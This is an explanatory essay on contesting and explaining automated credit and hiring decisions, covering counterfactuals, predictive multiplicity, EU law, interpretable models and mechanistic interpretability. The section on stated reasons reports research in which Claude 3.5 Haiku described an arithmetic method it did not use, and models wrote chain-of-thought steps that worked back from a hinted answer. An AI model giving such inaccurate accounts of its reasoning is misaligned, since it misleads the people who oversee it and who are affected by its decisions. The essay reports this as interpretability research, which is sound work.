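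Acceptance rates did not fall for a third method, which recommends only actions that make the person better qualified. König and colleagues therefore advise organisations to give only this kind of recommendation, though they also construct a case in which even this kind fails after retraining. A lender following their advice would tell people to repay debt out of income, not to move it elsewhere. To give such recommendations reliably, the lender has to know what causes people to repay, but it can build an accurate scoring model from inputs that only predict repayment.

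## Contestability: whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

A loan applicant who was wrongly refused needs evidence of the error, which advice about future applications does not provide. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. Evidence of a serious possibility of error may be enough to justify a review but not a reversal. Huang and Grote adopt the standard for a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify a reversal.

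### Three decisions about one applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues compare the lender's decision with two others it could have made. Let $y = 1$ if the applicant would in fact repay and $y = 0$ if not.

- The **normatively correct** decision is $d^* = y$, which means lending to exactly those people who would repay.
- The **epistemically correct** decision approves if $p(x) > \tau$, where $p(x)$ is the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's features $x$, and $\tau$ is the lender's threshold.
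- The **actual** decision approves if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$. It uses the lender's estimate $\hat{p}$ and the features on file, $\tilde{x}$, and either can be wrong.

Suppose a lender requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment, and 85 out of 100 people with the same features would repay. Their features warrant refusing all 100, so the refusals are epistemically correct, but 85 of them are normatively incorrect because those people would have repaid. If the true repayment rate for such people were 95 per cent and the model estimated it at 85 per cent, the refusals would be epistemically incorrect too.

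"Normatively" refers here to the lender's own aim, and the framework takes that aim and the threshold as given. An applicant who thinks that 90 per cent is too strict, or that counting inquiries is unfair, has an ethical objection. Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender is more likely to give way to an argument based on its own rules.

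### Four levels of challenge

| Level | What the applicant shows | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision doesn't fit the true outcome | Facts the model left out |
| Epistemic | The applicant's true features warranted approval | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly about the applicant or someone very similar | A counterfactual or Anchors explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
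| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for the applicant or someone very similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

If the file is accurate, an epistemic error implies a wrong decision somewhere nearby, and that implies a wrong estimate somewhere nearby. Neither implication holds in reverse. Normative errors are separate from this chain, since the 85 people above were misjudged although their features warranted refusal. Such errors are also the hardest to prove, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

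### Why an explanation finds an error only somewhere nearby

For counterfactuals, the argument runs as follows:

1. The counterfactual describes a person almost identical to the applicant.
2. People who are almost identical should get the same decision.
3. The model refuses the applicant and approves the other person.
4. The model is therefore wrong about at least one of them.
5. Nothing so far shows which one, so the refusal may be correct.

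Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. This difference looks absurd, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, because the mistake could be the approval at 1,382. (The tree was right in 68 per cent of test cases, and approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent, so a sensible lender wouldn't use it.) A small difference between applicants can also justify different decisions. For example, a lender may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

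This applicant can also argue that a smaller loan shouldn't be harder to repay, so if the lender stands by the approval at 1,382, it has to concede that the refusal at 1,344 was wrong. The lender's only alternative is to say that the approval was wrong, which is awkward enough to justify a review.

The argument about LIME starts from a rule about direction, for example that asking for more money should not raise the estimated chance of repayment. If LIME's simple model shows the estimate rising with the amount requested, and fits the credit model closely enough, some of the credit model's estimates nearby must be wrong. But a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. If the credit model puts someone's chance of repayment at 20 per cent when it is really 40, a lender with a threshold of 50 should refuse either way.

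For Anchors, the applicant has their own rule, for instance that a certain level of savings is enough for approval, and the anchor shows that the model refuses some people who meet it. This argument has a gap, because if the rule really is sufficient and the applicant meets it, the applicant could show that the refusal is wrong without the anchor. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample avoids this problem only because the person in it does not meet the rule. In practice, such rules are also rarely certain, since heavy debts can outweigh good savings.

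In discrimination cases, by contrast, a counterfactual can be enough to contest a decision by itself, for example if it shows that an employer would have interviewed a rejected candidate had they been white. As Huang and Grote point out, the objection is to the dependence on race, not to the accuracy of the estimate. But the applicant may never receive that counterfactual, because methods that look for the nearest one may return something about work experience. Combinations of characteristics also need checking, since a model might reject a candidate who would have succeeded only as both white and a man. With five yes-or-no characteristics that the employer must not use, ruling out discrimination takes 31 counterfactuals.

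### A wrong figure in the file

If an applicant's file in the loan example records 80 per cent utilisation but the true figure is 30 per cent, the applicant should have scored 660 − 30 + 12 − 40 = 602 and got the loan. This is the strongest kind of challenge because the applicant accepts everything about the model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model is epistemically correct and the true features would reverse the decision, the refusal was wrong, so the lender could defend it only by arguing that its own model is unsound.

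The applicant still has to discover the error. An applicant who reads "credit utilisation" in a US notice might become suspicious, but might instead conclude that 30 per cent was too high. A counterfactual that gives the limit of 32 per cent exposes the error, but the lender could truthfully have given one that cited 15 years of credit history instead, which would not reveal it.

Even the right counterfactual can fail to reveal a wrong decision if the file contains two errors. Suppose the applicant's true utilisation is 45 per cent and they made two inquiries. The correct score is 660 − 45 + 12 − 20 = 607, which is enough for approval. But if the applicant is told that they needed utilisation of "32 per cent or less", they will conclude that the refusal was right. They can find the errors only if they see the recorded values, which are 80 per cent utilisation and four inquiries. They can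 then prove the true figures and ask the lender to run the formula again.

Huang and Grote make the same point with a mortgage. A bank refuses Aisha because its system has too high a debt-to-income ratio for her, owing to a clerical slip, outdated records or a wrong formula. A counterfactual that gave the maximum ratio for approval would reveal the problem, but nothing ensures that she gets that one. They recommend that the bank confirm its records with her directly and rerun the application after any correction. They say this guarantees that any error will come to light, but that can be true only if the bank shows her the figures it calculated as well as her debts and income, because the ratio can be wrong even when the records are right.

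### Facts the model left out

A refusal that is right given the model's inputs can still be wrong because of a fact the model leaves out. Suppose the applicant has enough savings to cover two years of payments, but the loan formula doesn't count savings. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact "overruling evidence" and appeal to the principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence.

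They also offer a proof that considering more features never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, provided the lender's estimates are perfect. The claim holds for a threshold of 50 per cent but not in general. Suppose a lender requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment, and 92 per cent of a group would repay. It approves them all and is wrong about 8 per cent. The lender then learns a new fact that splits the group into halves with repayment rates of 99 and 85 per cent. It now refuses the second half and is wrong about 43 per cent of the group, nearly all of them people who would have repaid. The lender is still better off by its own standards, because a 90 per cent threshold treats a bad loan as nine times as costly as a missed good one. Lenders therefore have a reason to consider new evidence, but applicants as a group may not benefit.

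The lender seldom has a model that includes the fact in an applicant's favour, so the applicant must convince a person that it matters enough to change the decision. The lender will also reasonably suspect that applicants mention only what helps them.

An explanation can help someone find a fact that counts against a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that rates Yaojun, a vegan, at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that his risk would not be high if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and iron deficiency causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual can help him find this objection, but he needs to know a fair amount of medicine to recognise it.

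### When equally accurate models disagree

Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this disagreement as evidence against the lender's decision, arguing that the lender usually has no better reason to trust the model it chose than the others.

Suppose 30 of 100 equally good models approve an applicant and 70 refuse. If the applicant's features warrant approval, 70 models are wrong. If they warrant refusal, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this person:

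$$\Pr(\hat{d} \neq d) \geq \min\{\Pr(\hat{d} = 1),\ \Pr(\hat{d} = 0)\}$$

This minimum can never exceed one half, and it is the same whether the applicant was approved or refused. It also describes the process of drawing a model, not the particular refusal. If the features warrant refusal, all 70 refusals are correct. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains that multiplicity shows whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is right. Agreement among the models doesn't prove much either. If the file wrongly lists a figure as 80 per cent, all 100 models will use that figure, and they may all refuse.

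#### How often it happens

The share of people who receive conflicting predictions depends heavily on how researchers count. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports that, in one dataset on violent reoffending, models within 1 per cent of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9 per cent of African-Americans and 37.2 per cent of white people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) compared more than two million small decision trees on similar data and found conflicts for about 52 per cent of people. These figures count a person if even one model's prediction differs, so adding models can raise them but never lower them.

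*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tested 78 scoring models on 1,881 people released from Catalan prisons in 2019. The models did not all give the same result for about 30 per cent of these people, but two models picked at random agreed 91 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off. All 78 models were simple points systems with a fixed direction for each factor, and less constrained models might disagree more.

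The best evidence on lending comes from *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026), which trained up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets. The other models' decisions differed from the best model's 6.2 per cent of the time for people with the more common outcome and 13.8 per cent for those with the rarer one, usually default. Near the cut-off, the rate rose to between 50 and 80 per cent. Calibration, which rescales a model's estimates to match observed frequencies, reduced the averages to about 2 and 9 per cent, although it increased disagreement on two small datasets. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from how the models' scales lined up with the cut-off. Cavus used a 50 per cent cut-off throughout, a higher risk of default than most lenders would accept.

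Researchers also differ on which models count as equally good. In an experiment on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues' best model was 77.6 per cent accurate, and they included alternatives with accuracy as low as 67.6 per cent. A lender could fairly object that a model ten percentage points less accurate is worse.

#### Why disagreement should favour the applicant

According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), a refused applicant may have grounds to question the fairness and objectivity of the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. The disagreement between the models is a reason to review the decision, but it doesn't favour approval, because the choice of model was just as arbitrary for the people the lender accepted.

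Where models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo would use the lowest risk score that any model gives, following the legal principle that doubt benefits the defendant. An overestimate harms the prisoner, who usually can't see the scoring rule and so can't challenge it. Compared with their basic models, this policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43.0 to 27.8 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17.0 to 31.1 per cent. Overall accuracy improved, partly because the lower scores corrected for training data that contained too many reoffenders, a fault that a lender's model may not have.

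The principle is harder to apply to loans, because a refusal is not a punishment and the lender bears much of the cost of a default. If the lender had to approve everyone whom at least one of its models approved, the outcome would depend on how many models it had trained, since each new one could only add approvals. The applicant's best reply is that most disputed cases lie near the cut-off, where the lender risks little more than it does with people it narrowly accepts.

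*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) suggests that disagreement among good models may mean that a case is inherently difficult. Difficult cases call for more evidence, and Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight when models disagree about a person. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to review a decision, but Freiesleben and colleagues go too far when they list it among the grounds for reversing one.

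### European rights to the evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR arguably already gives people in the EU rights to all this evidence. Their reading is most convincing for recorded data. They cite Recital 71, which tells controllers to correct inaccuracies, but Articles 15 and 16 are a better basis because they give people binding rights to see their data and have errors corrected.

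When a decision neglects facts, they rely on the Article 22 right to express a point of view, under which the lender must hear the evidence but need not accept it.

They also want applicants to have "what-if" access, which would let them run the model on other inputs, and they read the right to an explanation broadly enough to include it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU suggested a counterfactual as one possible form of explanation, but it did not say that the applicant may choose which inputs to change.

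The claim to information about rival models is the weakest. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and the lender did not apply the rival models. Recital 71 mentions minimising the risk of errors but does not require disclosing that risk.

A paper by Frohnapfel and colleagues, which shares a co-author with Freiesleben's, finds some support in the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems must document accuracy for "specific persons", and the paper proposes reporting, for each person, the share of models that disagree with the majority. However, the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could plausibly comply with figures for age groups. The information would also go to authorities and the organisation using the system, not to the applicant.

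### Letting applicants question the model

As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people test several counterfactuals of their own choosing on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the field. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose rejections after personality tests led to a discrimination lawsuit. Behm knew his diagnosis but may not have realised that it was relevant to the test. A case worker could have suggested checking whether a better test result would have changed the outcome.

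Lenders can object to the cost, because case workers are expensive and any rival models would have to meet the same fairness and accountability standards as the one in use. The computing is less of a burden. Frohnapfel and colleagues found conflicts for 48 per cent of people with only 500 models, compared with 52 per cent with two million, and a lender could use one set of models for every applicant.

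Gaming is a more serious worry, since people who know what a model rewards can change superficial things. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people are best placed to do this. Lenders can also game the process. Cavus warns that an organisation could choose among equally accurate models to change one person's result and still pass an audit of overall performance. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose drawing these models at random, without regard to the applicant's data, but someone other than the lender would have to check that this was done.

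Unrestricted access to the model would also expose trade secrets. An applicant who knows their own data and score could change one input at a time and recover the entire loan formula with three queries. Huang and Grote accept a limit on the number of queries, and a lender could reveal less by answering only "approved" or "refused".

These objections are weak against showing applicants their own recorded data. Showing the data reveals nothing about the formula's weights, and applicants can't game the result if they have to prove the true figure. The lender can then run the corrected application itself, which takes one query.

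## Inherently interpretable models: avoiding the need for a separate explanation

Most of the trouble with attributions and counterfactuals arises because the lender uses a model that nobody can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the lender should change the model instead of looking for a better explanation of it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues roughly as follows:

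1. An explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be the model, so any other explanation is wrong somewhere.
2. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as income or the number of inquiries, a readable model is usually about as accurate as a complex one.
3. Decisions that seriously affect people should therefore use readable models.

### Whether every explanation is wrong somewhere

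Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the recipient can't tell which. Even when the two models agree, the imitation may use different features from the original. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

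This is a good argument against stand-in models and LIME, but it doesn't cover every statement about a complex model. "We would have approved you at 32 per cent utilisation" leaves out nearly everything about a model with 500 trees, but it may still be true, and running the model once will show whether it is. Similarly, a US notice has to be accurate about the principal reasons but doesn't have to be complete. So the first premise shows that no short explanation can replace a complex model in every use, but it doesn't show that every explanation is false.

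### Why an accurate model might also be simple

Rudin's theoretical argument for the second premise starts from predictive multiplicity, which means that many models can be equally accurate on the same task. When there are many such models, there is a fair chance that at least one is simple. This is a reason to look for a simple model, though it doesn't guarantee finding one.

Rudin also cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Her group entered a readable model instead, lost no accuracy and won a prize. In another of her examples, which uses data from Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. Files with fewer entries are also less likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1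 per cent of entries, 73 per cent of files with 130 entries contain an error, compared with 3 per cent of files with three entries.

### How readable models work

Lenders usually base a scorecard's points on the "weight of evidence" of each band of a feature, such as utilisation above 70 per cent:

$$\text{WoE}_k = \ln\left(\frac{g_k/G}{b_k/B}\right)$$

Here $g_k$ is the number of the lender's $G$ good borrowers who fall in band $k$, and $b_k$ is the number of its $B$ defaulters who do. If 10 per cent of good borrowers and 30 per cent of defaulters have utilisation above 70 per cent, the weight of evidence for that band is ln(1/3), or −1.10. To convert the weight of evidence into points, the online textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* multiplies it by the feature's weight and by $\text{PDO}/\ln 2$, where PDO is the number of points that doubles the odds of repayment.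 With a feature weight of 1 and a PDO of 20, everyone in the band loses 32 points.

A generalised additive model replaces the bands with a curve for each feature, and can add a few pairs of features that work together:

$$g(E[Y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

The left side is the prediction on a suitable scale, such as the log-odds of default. Each $f_j$ is a curve, and each $f_{jk}$ is a grid for one pair. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs, this is a generalised linear model.

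The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed by Microsoft Research, learns the curves with small decision trees. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) describes the procedure. The software starts with flat curves, fits a tiny tree to the model's current errors using one feature, and adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It repeats this for each feature in turn, cycling through them all up to thousands of times. Because each tree uses a single feature, all the trees for utilisation add up to one stepped curve. Finally, the software picks the most useful pairs of features and fits a grid for each in the same way.

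A lighter restriction, which Nair and colleagues recommend, is to fix only the direction of each feature's effect. Boosted-tree software does this by rejecting any split that would let predicted risk fall as debt rises, for example, and by limiting the values that later splits can produce. The model still has hundreds of trees that nobody can read. Neural networks can have both kinds of restriction. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) gives each feature its own small network, penalises jagged curves and forces the predicted number of claims to rise with a driver's bonus–malus level, which reflects past claims.

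### An exact contribution still needs a baseline

Suppose the lender in the loan example replaces the straight line for utilisation with a curve that deducts nothing up to 30 per cent, 40 points from there to 70 per cent, and 90 points above 70. The refused applicant, at 80 per cent, now scores 660 − 90 + 12 − 40 = 542. Utilisation contributes exactly −90, as it does for every applicant above 70 per cent, and the lender can read this from the curve without simulating a missing feature. The applicant can also see that cutting utilisation to 70 per cent would raise the score only to 592, while cutting it to 30 would raise it to 632, enough for approval.

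But the −90 is relative to someone with low utilisation. If the lender added 90 to the whole curve and subtracted 90 from the constant, every score would stay the same, but the applicant's utilisation would contribute zero. EBM software centres each curve on its average. A lender following Regulation B may instead use the people it narrowly approved as the baseline, and the choice of baseline can still change the top reason, as it did with the original formula.

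Including pairs of features adds another choice, because the same scores can be divided in different ways between the curves for single features and the grid for the pair. The model for the lender that subtracts 60 points if utilisation is high or there are at least four inquiries could take off 60 for each and give 60 back when both are true. It could instead have flat curves and a grid with −60 in three of its four cells. The scores are identical, but an applicant with both problems would read in the first version that each took off 60 points, and in the second that neither took off anything on its own. Krúpová and colleagues acknowledge that such decompositions aren't unique, and point to a method for choosing a standard one. A person can at least look at a four-cell grid, but in the team's boosted-tree model of car insurance claims, the prediction for a single policyholder involved interactions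 among as many as eight features.

### Measured accuracy

Credit researchers usually compare models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. How much AUC a readable model loses depends heavily on which one researchers test. The credit benchmark *PaMIR* (2026) compares boosted trees with logistic regression, while *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) includes EBMs and uses datasets that are not limited to credit.

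| Data | Readable model | AUC | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 0.703 | 0.857 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | Logistic regression | 0.735 | 0.786 |
| South German credit | Logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.783 |
| Average of 24 real datasets | EBM | 0.9080 | 0.9094 |

Logistic regression does well when the lender knows few outcomes. In *PaMIR*, it was slightly ahead on average with fewer than 300 known outcomes and fell behind with more. Some of the large gaps probably arise because logistic regression fits straight lines to the data. Dividing features into bands doesn't always fix this. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) did so with the Taiwanese features in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, and logistic regression still trailed boosted trees by 0.056.

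EBMs nearly match boosted trees because they can fit a curve to each feature. Simpler models in the same comparison, designed to be small enough for a person to understand, trailed the best models by 0.006 to 0.014. Additive models also fall further behind when many features interact at once.

Fixing the direction of features' effects reduces predictive performance only slightly on large datasets. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, tested three boosted-tree packages on five public datasets. The constraints reduced AUC by an average of 0.1 per cent on more than a million LendingClub loans, 0.2 per cent on Give Me Some Credit and 1.1 per cent on the Taiwanese credit-card data. The largest loss was 2.4 per cent, on about 10,500 Polish companies, where the errors in the predicted probabilities also grew by 13 per cent. Koklev fixed the direction of 41 of the 64 features in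 the Polish data but only three of eight for LendingClub, so the small loss on LendingClub partly reflects how few features were constrained.

Meanwhile, the most accurate models have become harder to interpret. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. TabPFN-3, a neural network that its developers trained in advance on artificial tables, came first with an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for the best boosted trees. It takes the lender's past loans and the new application as input, without fitting a formula to that lender.

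In insurance the differences look tiny. On 163,212 Belgian motor policies, the main error measure in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* was 0.3803 for a generalised linear model, 0.3801 for an EBM, 0.3798 for boosted trees and 0.3788 for the paper's own readable network. But most of the error in predicting claims is luck. For the cost of French car claims, Krúpová and colleagues report an error of 0.8029 if every policyholder gets the average prediction, 0.7364 for a linear model and 0.7318 for an EBM with pairs. The EBM's error is 0.6 per cent lower than the linear model's, yet it removes 7 per cent more of the error than the linear model does. Boosted trees scored 0.7332, so the most accurate model in that test was a readable one. (Two of the three researchers work for an actuarial firm, which supplied the data.)

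### What a small gap means for applicants

Suppose a lender approves 7,000 of its 10,000 applicants, and 1,000 of the 10,000 would default. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of equal width. Then 374 of the approved applicants default if the model's AUC is 0.750, compared with 353 if it is 0.764. With the higher AUC, the lender could instead approve about 330 more people at the default rate it would have with the lower one.

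The 0.014 gap for the least accurate compact model is therefore worth debating. The 0.0014 gap between the EBM and the best boosted trees would mean about two defaults or 30 approvals. Under the same assumptions, replacing logistic regression with boosted trees for the Taiwanese credit cards would prevent almost 80 defaults. The second premise is therefore well supported for EBMs but often false for plain logistic regression.

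### The case for complex models

Companies that sell or use complex models say that interpretable ones lose much more accuracy. Zest AI, which sells complex models, maintains that choosing a more interpretable model almost always sacrifices significant accuracy, and that lenders then either refuse people who would repay or lend to people who can't. It says that switching to more accurate machine learning has in many cases raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40 per cent without more defaults. That figure compares the new models with whatever the lenders used before, not with an EBM built on the same data. Much of an increase that large probably comes from better data or from replacing an outdated method.

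The large banks that worked with FinRegLab also have an interest in the models they have built. They expect machine learning to find finer patterns and to help assess people whom traditional scores can't, including the 12.5 per cent of US adults who in 2020 had too little credit history for the most common scores. Some of this benefit would come from new data, such as bank account records, which an interpretable model could also use.

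As a compromise, Kanziga and colleagues used boosted trees to correct a scorecard's errors. On the Taiwanese data, the combined model matched boosted trees alone, with an AUC of 0.776. They also used it to predict who had a bank account in East African survey data. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a prediction in which the unreadable correction played a large part, and people with primary schooling or less were 32 points more likely than those with more education. The predictions of a partly readable model may therefore be hardest to interpret when they concern people with little power to challenge them.

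Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate their best interpretable model was. The weaker proposal fits the evidence better, because the accuracy gap between black boxes and interpretable models varies so much between datasets. It would also force lenders to build an interpretable model before rejecting it.

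### Where readability runs out

An additive model with 300 features has 300 curves and 44,850 possible pairs. One of the datasets that Baesens and colleagues used has 2,986 variables. The contributions to each applicant's score would still be exact, and software could rank them, but no person could check the whole model. Many features are ratios or combinations of other figures, and an exact contribution from "change in balance divided by average limit" won't mean much to a borrower. Even a few curves can be hard to interpret. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that the pair grids in EBMs are often too irregular for practitioners to compare with what they know about the subject. Koike gets close to the same accuracy with much smoother shapes.

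Rudin suggests that a model can be long if each explanation is short. A lender could have hundreds of rules such as "refuse if there is a recent late payment and a high share of late accounts", and show the applicant one that applied. That rule would be a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, but poor advice if other rules also applied, because the applicant would be refused again after fixing the first problem.

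A readable model can also be unfair. The three-rule list that matched COMPAS predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, regardless of his record. Anyone can see this rule and object to it, which is an advantage over a secret score. But a curve for postcode doesn't show whether postcode is acting as a proxy for race. Finding that out requires comparing the model's results across racial groups.

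The approach also depends on having meaningful features. A single pixel in a photograph isn't meaningful on its own, so Rudin's group built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. These classifiers were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. People can read the final sum of similarity scores, but a neural network still computes each score. Nobody has an equivalent list of meaningful inputs for a language model, whose response to one word can depend on every word before it.

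## Mechanistic interpretability: reading a model's internals

A lender can give a language model two very different jobs. In the easier one, another model makes the decision and the language model only puts that model's attributions into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in this way. The letter gives the applicant's estimated risk as 70 per cent, against a limit of 25 per cent, and names the length of the loan as the main reason, all of which matches the figures in the prompt. It also suggests asking for a loan of about 18 months, although attributions can't show whether the lender would approve one. Anyone who has the figures can still check such a letter line by line.

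In the harder job, the language model reads the application itself and decides. There is no table of points to compare its reasons with, and often no fixed list of features either, because the input is free text. This isn't standard practice in lending. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) explains that language models usually predict default less well than established credit models when the data are tables of figures, and that lenders are more likely to use them to extract facts from documents. In recruitment, by contrast, platforms are already building language models into their screening of candidates, according to *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025).

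Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal parts of a neural network that produce its behaviour, and test each finding by changing those parts. They need the model's weights, which an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet doesn't have, so for many of the models in use only the developer could do this research.

### From activations to internal features

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning and may be high for several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

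A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts the activations $a$ into a much longer list $h$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. In the form that *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives,

$$h = \sigma(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d h + b_d$$

where the $W$s and $b$s are weights and $\sigma$ is usually a function that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

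$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in $h$, which pushes most of them to zero. Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses $\lambda$, and a higher value gives shorter lists but worse reconstructions.

Researchers call each entry of $h$ a feature, but credit modellers already use that word for an input such as income, so "internal feature" is clearer. To find out what an internal feature represents, a researcher reads the passages on which it is most active. If these include "maxed out my cards" and "no credit left", the researcher might label it "high card debt". The label is a guess from examples and may be too broad or too narrow.

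### Tracing a circuit and testing it

A list of active internal features doesn't show which of them affected the output. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic, maps their influence on one another:

1. The researchers train a replacement model, in which internal features take the place of the original's neurons. Each one reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the layers from there on.
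2. For the text they want to study, they add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on. The two models now give exactly the same output for this text.
3. They draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input words, the active internal features, the errors and the possible outputs. The arrow from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, which is the source's activity times the strength of the connection.
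4. They remove the weakest nodes and arrows, and group internal features with related meanings by hand. The standard setting removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it by changing the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows "Dallas" activating features for Texas, which then help produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Feature attribution on the input words could have shown that "Dallas" mattered, but not that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

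Another of their tests is closer to a decision about a person. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and the model proposed asking about visual disturbances. Internal features for pre-eclampsia were active, although the word didn't appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead proposed asking about loss of appetite, which fits the other candidate diagnosis, gallbladder disorders. A comparable result for a loan might be that a sentence in the applicant's letter activates internal features for job loss, and that suppressing them turns the refusal into an approval.

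### A stated reason that was not the cause

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. The attribution graph shows two routes that together produce this answer. One estimates the size of the sum and leads to an internal feature for "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again within that conversation and found the same internal features as before. The explanation was partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9 to get the final 5. But it got the rest of the answer from a rough estimate, which it didn't mention, rather than by carrying a 1.

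Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the model learning the two skills separately. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, and it learns to do sums through whatever changes to its weights make its answers more accurate. People have also written many refusal letters, so a language model that has to explain a refusal could cite high card balances because loan officers often do, whether or not the balances affected its own output.

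A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is more likely to give the real reason for the answer, because it is part of the input the model uses to produce that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude's written steps matched its internal ones on a problem that needed the square root of 0.64. But on a problem that needed the cosine of a large number, Claude described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, writing steps that would lead to the hinted result.

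*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) tries to automate this comparison by tracing a circuit for selected sentences of the reasoning and looking for mismatches. But for most purposes, a simpler test is to change a detail in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the reasoning mentions that detail.

### Hiring decisions that changed with the name

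Karvonen and Marks ran that test on hiring. They took 111 real résumés from people in information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. A language model decided whether to interview each one. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and in a bare setting these kept the gap between Black and white candidates below 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested.

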